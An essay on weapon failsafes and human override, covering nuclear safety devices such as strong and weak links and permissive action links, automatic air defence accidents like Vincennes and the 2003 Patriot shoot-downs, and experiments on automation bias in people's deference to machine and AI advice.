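In the early years, preventing an accidental nuclear detonation was fairly easy. Crews kept a capsule of nuclear material apart from the bomb and inserted it shortly before use, often in the air, so an earlier crash could set off only the conventional explosive. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, regard this as the ultimate in safety against nuclear detonation, because no complete weapon existed until assembly. But assembly took time, and in the late 1950s the United States wanted weapons that could leave within minutes of a warning, so it began sealing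 the nuclear material inside them at the factory.

In 1958 an officer assured President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation approached zero, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' arming and safety systems, acknowledged in a study the next year that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the weapons had to be ready. It estimated the risk of a spontaneous detonation, excluding human error, at one in 100 million.

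### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. Pins blocked each bomb's internal power supply, and the crew could pull them out from the cockpit with lanyards. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled the lanyards and the pins came out.

The first bomb then went through its normal sequence. Its generator started as it left the aircraft, its pressure switches closed, its parachute opened and its batteries came on. When it hit the ground, a crush switch sent the firing signal. The signal did not reach the detonators because one switch, which the crew controlled, was still set to "safe".

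The second bomb's parachute failed to open, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned the indicator on its safety switch to "armed" but also wrecked the contacts inside, a safe failure that nobody had designed.

Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who later analysed the accident, counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) reports that one did not work in the air and that the breakup defeated two more. Assigning each of the four a failure rate of one in 1,000 and multiplying would have given a combined rate of one in a trillion. The remaining mechanism was a switch of a type that had moved by accident in some 30 other incidents, according to a Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes. An engineer in the film concedes that one could also say the bomb worked exactly as designed. That is true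 of the last switch, but a common cause, the breakup, had defeated two of the other three mechanisms.

The pins and lanyards also show how additions to a weapon can interact. A pin pulled by hand is easy to understand, but once lanyards tied the pins to the aircraft, the bending of the airframe could arm the bomb. Theories of accidents in complex systems later emphasized hidden connections like this. In 1959 General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had proposed removing the lanyards, mainly because he thought other arrangements would work better in operations. The military had already begun removing them when the bombs fell, and Sandia's analysts urged it to hurry.

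When Jones judged the safeguards "not complex enough", he was writing about a switch that a simple low-voltage current could operate. The designers who eventually replaced such switches required a much more complicated signal but kept the lock itself mechanical, so his judgment doesn't necessarily count against simplicity.

### Strong links and weak links

Two more B-52 crashes, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattered radioactive material widely. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the military to the civilian weapons agency, set numerical limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation (reproduced in Wolfgang, 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). The probability must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal storage and handling before launch, or one in a million per warhead exposed to a fire, crash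 or other abnormal event.

Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each accident had involved one warhead that only just met the accident limit, the combined chance of a nuclear detonation would have been about 1 in 31,000. The older weapons in those accidents did not have to meet any such limit.

Sandia's engineers had previously tried to calculate what a damaged weapon would do, assuming, for example, that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuits. Plummer and Greenwood say that some of these assumptions had no technical basis, and that a fire could quite easily put 28 volts across a safety switch. So from the early 1970s Sandia developed a design in which a few special parts would fail predictably whatever happened to the rest of the weapon.

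The parts needed for a nuclear detonation sit inside a barrier that keeps out electricity and other forms of energy. Energy can enter only through strong links, which are rugged mechanical locks that should survive fire, crushing and shock. Each lock opens only after receiving a particular pattern, often 24 pulses of two kinds in the right order. There are 16,777,216 possible patterns of that length, and designers avoid any that an accident might plausibly generate. Most strong links jam after one wrong pulse.

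A weapon normally has two strong links in series, with different mechanisms and patterns. In the first generation, one responded to a signal that a person intended to use the weapon, and the other to a signal that the weapon was on its proper trajectory. The two links closely resemble the two locks of an ordinary fuze, and their combined chance of failure is calculated the same way, with each link having a one in 1,000 chance of failing.

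A long enough fire will destroy any strong link, so both could fail from the same cause. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fails before the strong links do, leaving the weapon unable to fire. It is often a capacitor made with materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares the strong and weak links to a steel padlock and an ice cream bar, which melts long before the padlock softens.

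The weak link has to get as hot as the strong links do. In the first generation of these weapons, the capacitor that served as the weak link was not always close to the strong links, and Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a local hot spot could have damaged a strong link first. The design also spread slowly. The first weapons to use it entered service in 1977, and in 1998 the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no strong links of this kind, partly because there was little room for them.

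### Code locks and the officers who disliked them

A strong link guards against accidents, so its pattern does not need to be secret. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right codes. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, two codes must be entered at nearly the same time so that nobody can arm a weapon alone.

Permissive action links (PALs) were meant to stop unauthorised use of American weapons stationed overseas, according to the National Security Archive's (2022) summary of Stevens (2001). *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a history by Stevens, a retired Sandia engineer, treats this as "use control", separate from safety and security.

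The military objection is that a weapon that needs a code from headquarters cannot be fired if the communications link is lost. The Navy accepted a similar restriction on its surface ships, where the local commander held a removable part until the decision to fire. For missiles on submarines, such a procedure was intolerable because it would reduce readiness.

Officers also resented other safety devices. When Sandia promoted sensors that would keep a warhead from arming until launch, its staff called the sensors "goofproofers". Air Force officers answered that they had no "goof off" personnel. In 1974 a Sandia vice-president wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or modified. Stevens recalls that the Pentagon and the civilian weapons agency mostly responded by delaying, and that some defence officials reacted furiously when Sandia showed them burned and crushed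 components. Stevens took part in these disputes, and the officers would probably have described them differently.

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for the missiles' launch locks to eight zeros, and that crews used a checklist to make sure the dials showed only zeros. If so, the command had installed the locks as ordered but left them open. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code. Blair had first-hand experience, and the Air Force had a reputation to protect, but the public evidence does not establish which account is correct. The codes locked the missile's launch system rather than the warhead, and even with the dials set to zeros, several officers still had to turn keys together to launch.

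In the 1980s the Army planned exercises for its Pershing II missile in which a computerised countdown would stop one second before launch. The exercises were meant to prevent human error, but Stevens feared that someone could use the arrangements to launch a missile without authority, and he formally dissented. The Army responded by adding a separate safe-and-arm device to the first stage that needed its own coded signal. The device was an extra component, but engineers could examine it separately from the countdown software.

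### Retaliation after the commanders are dead

The best argument against safe failure comes from nuclear deterrence. If every missile became unusable when it lost its link to the national leadership, an enemy who could kill the leaders and cut the links in one strike would have a reason to attack first, because it would have no retaliation to fear. Weapons that are very unlikely to go off by accident could therefore make a deliberate nuclear war more likely.

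Leaders can reduce this danger by authorizing commanders in advance to fire. At a meeting in January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed doing so, partly because of the risk of accidents. Wellerstein quotes the meeting notes, in which McNamara cited the North Carolina crash as a case where a nuclear explosion had been avoided "by the slightest margin of chance".

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system entered service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it, later described how it operated. The high command would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation and shocks of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If the sensors detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They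 could launch rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Perimeter was fail-deadly because losing contact with the leadership moved it towards firing. At least in Yarynich's account, the officers in the bunker still had to decide whether to fire, so the system was not fully automatic. He said that the designers had considered a version without the officers but that the Soviet Union had not built it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

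Yarynich thought Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. A leader who receives a doubtful warning of attack has only minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles arrive. If retaliation is certain even after a successful strike, the leader can wait to find out whether the warning is false. However, the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and Western readers first learned of it from Blair in 1993. It could hardly have deterred an American president who did not know it existed, so its main benefit during the Cold War would have been to make Soviet leaders less likely to launch in haste.

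The argument depends on an enemy gaining a great deal by silencing the weapon's commanders, so it is much weaker for a gun guarding an ammunition store.

The signals Perimeter needed could also share a cause. It required evidence of a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the General Staff, and one accidental nuclear explosion near the command centre could produce both. Sandia's 1959 study had already warned that an accident might look like the start of a surprise attack. If such an accident had happened during a crisis, with Perimeter already switched on, only the officers in the bunker could have prevented a launch, and they would have had no contact with anyone who knew what had happened.

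## Automatic air defence and the operator who could stop it, 1980 to 2007

Perimeter could leave the last decision to officers in a bunker because retaliation could wait a few minutes, but a warship has less time than that to shoot at an incoming sea-skimming missile. From about 1980 navies therefore bought guns that could open fire by themselves, and armies followed with missile batteries. Crews could still stop these weapons, but several times over the next three decades they did not do so in time, or released a weapon too early.

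### How many seconds a crew has

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. If the antenna is 20 metres above the sea and an anti-ship missile flies at 5 metres, the radar can first detect it about 27 kilometres away, and waves, weather or nearby land often shorten that distance. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, and a fast supersonic one about 800. The defenders need to destroy the missile at least a kilometre from the ship, or the wreckage may still hit it.

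The time available is the detection range minus that last kilometre, divided by the missile's speed. Suppose a person needs 20 seconds to notice the new track, decide it is hostile and press a button.

| Missile first detected at | Speed | Seconds until it is 1 km away | Seconds left after the person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 300 m/s | 80 | 60 |
| 25 km | 800 m/s | 30 | 10 |
| 10 km | 300 m/s | 30 | 10 |
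| 10 km | 800 m/s | 11 | none |
| 5 km | 300 m/s | 13 | none |

The gun must also turn and fire in whatever time remains. A drilled operator who is expecting an attack might need only five seconds, which would leave about six seconds in the fourth row. But if four missiles arrive together and he spends 20 seconds on each in turn, he needs 80 seconds, and he has that long only against the slow missiles detected at long range.

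*Meaning-less Human Control*, a survey of 28 air defence systems, traces modern close-in weapons to worries in the 1970s that existing defences reacted too slowly to low-flying missiles. It dates the American Phalanx gun's entry into service to 1980 and cites an estimate that its maker has sold 850.

Leaving such a gun on standby can also endanger a crew. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in the Persian Gulf. Two missiles hit her and killed 37 sailors while her Phalanx was on standby. American captains in the Gulf still had the attack on their minds the following year.

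### Where the stop control sits

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre rotary gun with its own radars. In automatic mode it searches, picks out objects approaching fast enough to be a threat, and fires without further orders. In manual mode it searches and picks out targets in the same way, but fires only when an operator orders it to. A "hold fire" control in the ship's operations room stops the gun from firing while its radars keep working.

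Aegis, which entered service in 1983, is a much larger system that connects a cruiser's or destroyer's main radar, computers, displays and missiles. The crew can order every shot, or the captain can approve rules in advance and let the ship fire at any track that meets them. A firing key controls whether missiles can launch.

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes. Hawley (2017), who worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years as an army engineering psychologist, describes them in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the battery will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it will fire unless an operator halts it. In both modes the operator can abort a missile in flight, and the crew can put the launchers on standby, which prevents them from firing.

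According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that altitude, a fast object coming down was very probably a warhead. Patriot works lower down, where airliners and friendly aircraft fly, and in automatic mode its operators have few chances to influence an engagement, other than by stopping it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it in combat in 1991 against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to manage each step.

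### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the radar's measurements and most operators' button presses. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could therefore compare these records with what the crew remembered.

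Aegis detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, just after it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The system correctly recorded that the aircraft was inside a civil air corridor, climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code.

The crew came to believe that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator's identification equipment briefly showed a military code that Iranian F-14s used, and he announced an F-14. The code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground. He had selected the airliner on his display, but his interrogator stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds instead of following it. Later another operator reported several times, eventually yelling, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. It was actually climbing through 12,000 feet at a steady 380 knots. The captain's air defence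 adviser passed the report on without checking the true altitude, which was on the display in front of him. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude.

The override was about as strong as it could be, because no missile could launch until an operator authorised it and the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key. He had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. For much of that time he was fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his two guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment around the operations room. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, put the captain's real decision time at under a minute. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off until the airliner was about ten miles away.

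An officer on Vincennes jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two of the crew recalled identifying it, correctly, as a civilian flight, and her captain judged it no threat to his own ship. Neither the officer's warning nor the assessments on Sides changed what Rogers believed about the aircraft when he turned the key.

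The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system. The crew trusted each other over an accurate machine, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. The case counts against Scharre's argument that requiring a person to authorise each engagement creates a natural fail-safe.

Automatic fire would not necessarily have spared the airliner. Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and a rule such as "fire on anything that approaches from Iran and ignores warnings" would have matched Flight 655.

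The reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have decided the outcome. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air defence adviser, but the defence secretary withdrew it on Crowe's advice. The Pentagon, which was judging its own officers, found no negligence and put much of the blame on Iran. Crowe conceded four years later that the ship had been in Iranian waters. But the finding that the airliner was climbing comes from the recordings, and the crew of Sides also remembered it climbing.

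Some of the recommended remedies were modest, such as showing altitude on the big screens and making the identification equipment follow the aircraft that the operator had selected. A captain who could see the true altitude might still have fired, but he would have had a reason to hesitate.

### Phalanx in exercises

Phalanx guns have caused deaths and losses in training. In October 1989 the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. The crew had a hold-fire control, but they had only seconds to realise that the falling drone still met the gun's criteria for a threat.

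On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. The destroyer's Phalanx tracked the aircraft instead and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators blamed the ship's gunnery officer for ordering fire before the aircraft had left the area the gun could engage.

Here too the crew had an override within reach. They knew a friendly aircraft was in front of the gun, since the exercise depended on it, and they could have waited as long as they liked before releasing the gun to fire. Once they had released it, they had almost no time to correct the mistake, because a Phalanx of that era fired about 50 rounds a second. A hold-fire control is most useful before anything has gone wrong, and it works then only if nobody lifts it too early.

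### Three Patriot incidents in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 2348 GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The pilot and navigator died. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. A suspected power fault had stopped this equipment, a transponder, from answering coded radio challenges. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the transponder had seemed to the crew to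 be working normally.

Patriot's computer classified tracks by how they flew. According to *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a copy of the British findings on a pilots' forum, its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began its descent to land. The British board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have. The rule would have been just as simple but would have matched fewer friendly aircraft.

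The Patriot crew could have declined to fire, but they had about a minute to decide and little information with which to question the computer's classification. The battery was working "autonomously", meaning it was cut off from the wider air defence network, so nobody with a better picture could easily correct it. Training had also taught the crew to react quickly and engage early.

In the second incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the radar because he thought it belonged to an enemy missile battery. No one was hurt. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes the incident briefly but does not name the type of aircraft. The Patriot battery did not fire, and its soldiers could have stopped it from firing, but they had no control over the pilot's weapon. The pilot could have held fire, but he had reason to think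 a missile might already be on its way.

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Commanders had already added a safeguard meant to prevent Patriots from shooting down another friendly aircraft.

### Why standby did not save the F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. Hawley reports that they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby while the radars and computers remained in automatic mode. In effect the launchers were in a safe state, because no missile could launch unless someone acted.

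Then the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare. But the computers had already classified a target as hostile, and in automatic mode they did not need anyone's approval to engage it, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor used its own radar seeker for the last part of its flight, and the seeker detected White's aircraft where the ballistic missile should have been.

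The two locks on a fuze in the last section help to explain the failure. The launchers should also have had two locks, standby and a person's decision to fire, but automatic mode had removed the second. That left standby, which protected aircraft only while nobody thought a missile was coming. The same false track that gave the computers a target also gave the director his reason to take the launchers off standby.

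If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have readied the launchers. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

He could still have had the interceptor aborted in flight. If it averaged a kilometre a second and the target was 20 kilometres away, he would have had 20 seconds. An Army board decided that he had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. Hawley's view is more convincing, because a man who believes he is watching a successful engagement has no reason to abort it.

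Somebody who knew better could stop a crew from firing. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who described a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting in on a crew and shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

### Trained to trust the machine

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, identified three main shortfalls behind the 2003 incidents. The military system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. The radars and command posts of the different services did not share a common picture, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's operating rules, displays and software did not suit the war. The battery was largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the software. That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine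 enemy missiles, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

Patriot had far more chances to shoot down a friendly aircraft by mistake than to engage an enemy missile. Its two mistaken shoot-downs in 41,000 sorties amount to only one in 20,500, but they made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American batteries that Hawley (2007) counts in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. For only one engagement in 100 to be a mistake, with nine real missiles in the sky, Patriot could shoot down no more than about one friendly aircraft per 450,000 sorties.

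The Board wanted more operator involvement and control, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and a repaired identification system. The corridors would make the system somewhat safer without requiring the operator to act, much as the second fence makes the fence gun safer.

Hawley looked at how the operators came to trust the software so much. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The developers did not fully correct the fault, and the warning did not reach the people who trained the crews. After the apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the Patriot community taught crews to react fast and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. The Army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little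 training.

This is automation bias, which psychologists were also studying in laboratories. Hawley is reluctant to blame the operators, because the crews of 2003 did what their instructors had taught them and what their commanders expected. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Hawley also doubts that training alone can solve the problem, because an operator who watches a reliable machine for weeks will struggle to stay alert and will be slow to work out what is happening when it fails.

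Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, to no effect. His account is therefore partly one of his own vindication, though the Board reached similar conclusions about trust in the software. He regards such shoot-downs as "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex, fast-moving systems. In *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2016), expects the same of autonomous weapons.

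The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks on decisions to fire, and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that soldiers still moved on before they became expert, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. American policy had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience officials treated the mere presence of a person at the console as enough.

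### Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa's Northern Cape, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. The gun has two 35-millimetre barrels, which either its crew or a radar and computer can aim.

Accounts of the cause conflict. An army spokesman said soon afterwards that the computerised gun had jammed, that there had been some kind of explosion, and that the gun had then fired uncontrollably. On that basis, many reports blamed a software fault, and Lohatla became a standard example of a robot weapon firing out of control. The official inquiry instead blamed an undetected mechanical failure, reportedly a small pin that had sheared in the mechanism for switching between powered and hand-operated aiming. If that is right, the accident reveals little about automatic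 target selection, because the gun had not selected anyone as a target.

Reports also differ on how long the gun fired. According to some early reports, it emptied both of its 250-round magazines, while others described a short burst. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, so the pair fire roughly 18 a second. At that rate, a two-second burst would use about 37 rounds, and emptying the magazines would take about 27 seconds, long enough for someone standing close by to try to intervene.

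Early newspaper reports said that a young officer tried to stop the gun and failed. She could hardly have begun to do so in a two-second burst. The crew had been around the gun while it was jammed, but it is unclear whether anyone knew it could still turn under power and fire.

A solid metal stop that kept the barrels from turning towards the neighbouring guns would have worked without anyone having to react, and equally well against a software fault or a broken pin. The fence gun's fixed arc used the same principle. But a gun with such a stop cannot follow an aircraft through the blocked arc, which matters in war but not much on a firing range.

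### What automatic fire stopped

Patriot's record in 2003 is the best evidence on the other side. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had intercepted eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged, and probably the ninth. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who was more sceptical. She pointed out that the ballistic missiles were slower and easier targets than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot could not cope with Iraqi cruise missiles flying close to the ground. The Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but argued that the task was still fairly demanding because they had a short range and had to be hit high up in case they carried chemical weapons.

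We can't know how many people those nine missiles would have killed, since some might have landed in empty desert, but a single missile can kill many. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to engage it. The official audit that Ding (2024) cites traced the failure to software. The battery had run for about 100 hours without a restart, and its clock had drifted by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar was searching the wrong part of the sky. An operator with an abort control could not help, because there was no engagement to abort. More people died from this one failure to engage than from the two mistaken shoot-downs of 2003, which killed three airmen.

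The clearest case at sea came after this period, in January 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. At 300 metres a second, the missile would have hit in between five and six seconds, too little time for anyone to assess the track and then approve the shot.

The case for automatic fire is therefore strong when the missile is close or when many arrive at once. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports it against a mass attack, because operators who checked every target would be overwhelmed. The case is weaker for a battery that faces nine missiles in a month among thousands of friendly aircraft. A single ballistic missile may still leave too little time for approval, but the crew can use the quiet days to narrow the classification criteria, check the identification codes and confirm which mode each battery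 is in.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers approved each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that approval, so the rule was nearly the same as switching Patriot off. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, which Hawley attributes to luck.

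## Experiments on whether people stop a machine that is wrong, 1998 to 2026

Investigators of the Patriot shoot-downs had to reconstruct what each crew had seen and believed. In an experiment, researchers can make a machine give wrong answers on purpose and count the people who stop it. Those who don't may have missed the error, noticed it but deferred to the machine, or acted too late. Other people stop a machine that is right, which in war can let an attacker through.

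Most of the experiments test advice on a screen rather than a weapon about to fire, so they are better evidence of deference than of missed errors or slow reactions.

### Not noticing

The early research is dated because it used cockpit automation much simpler than today's. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes simulated flights in which pilots of aircraft with computerised displays could make two kinds of error. They could miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an omission error) or follow the machine against other evidence (a commission error). A guard supervising the fence gun would make an omission error if the gun turned towards a farmer and the guard didn't look up because no alarm had sounded.

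*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Those without the computer did better than those whose computer was very reliable but not perfect. *Automation*, a related study, attributed omission errors to the presence of the aid rather than to general complacency. But the aid modestly improved performance on all the events where it did not fail, so its overall value depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. These results may not apply in combat, where a missed warning can kill people and a soldier under fire might watch more closely or be too busy to watch at all.

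A more accurate machine can make this problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found more automation bias among people whose aid was always highly accurate than among those whose aid varied in accuracy. Hawley had the same concern about Patriot crews.

Extra warnings help only if people heed them. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task resembling flight control while an alarm warned them of nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with the alarm less and did better at the flying task. Ignoring a poor alarm may be sensible, but pilots who make a habit of it are more likely to ignore a true alert.

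The number of weapons an operator controls also matters. In the 2000s Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had people redirect simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles to new targets in flight. Operators coped with 8 or 12 missiles but performed worse with 16. That work is also old, and a missile that flies for an hour towards a fixed target leaves an operator far more time than a drone diving on a truck.

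### Noticing but deferring

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available, yet virtually all of them shut down an engine. Some may have assumed that they had missed something, rather than trusted the display blindly. They may also have been cautious, since shutting down one healthy engine on a large airliner is usually less dangerous than ignoring a real fire. Deferring to a weapon usually means letting it shoot, so we can't infer from the cockpit result how many soldiers would do that.

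A second crew member does not necessarily help stop a machine that is wrong. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes flight crews who received wrong automated cues. These crews made the wrong choice more often than crews with only a paper checklist, and talked to each other less before deciding.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people defer to a robot in a simulated drone war. At each of 12 destinations, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, which the participant had to recall. A robot partner agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, half the time each. The participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

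The researchers tried to make the choice feel serious by showing pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot's script described it as fallible and left the final decision to the participant. In the first experiment, some people sat opposite a life-sized humanoid robot and others saw it projected on a screen. In the second, people met one of three robots online. The plainest gave its verdicts in a text box.

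| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 American adults online |
| First identifications that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identifications right when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's form made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed 65.1 per cent of their identifications when the plainest robot disagreed, and 67.9 per cent when the humanoid did. People's confidence in their own answers mattered more. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. People were also less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy, and so to kill, than from enemy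 to civilian.

The participants could not check their answers because the mark had disappeared. Someone who was unsure could reasonably change an answer when a partner that seemed competent disagreed. The experiments show how much people defer when they have only a fading memory to compare with the machine's answer, whereas a drone operator with live video can often look again. Participants did not need military experience, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting.

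One proposed way to reduce overtrust is to design interfaces that make people think before they see the machine's advice, for example by imposing a period of deliberation or showing the answer only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but on a weapon both would use up time.

### Experience with AI, and the cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) describes a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as its tail shape. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

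The researchers scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. After advice from the AI, people with the lowest scores changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with middling scores and fell to 16 per cent among those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little, but few respondents were at the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

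These percentages also count changes made after correct advice, so the share who followed bad advice was lower. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. People who had failed every practice round changed their answer over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft, an estimated 8.3 per cent of cadets' answers followed the AI's advice when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent of the civilians'. Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

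Training is a plausible explanation, but the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The study also could not detect omission errors, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. They may therefore have recorded a rejection when a cadet identified the aircraft correctly, received advice that agreed and kept the answer.

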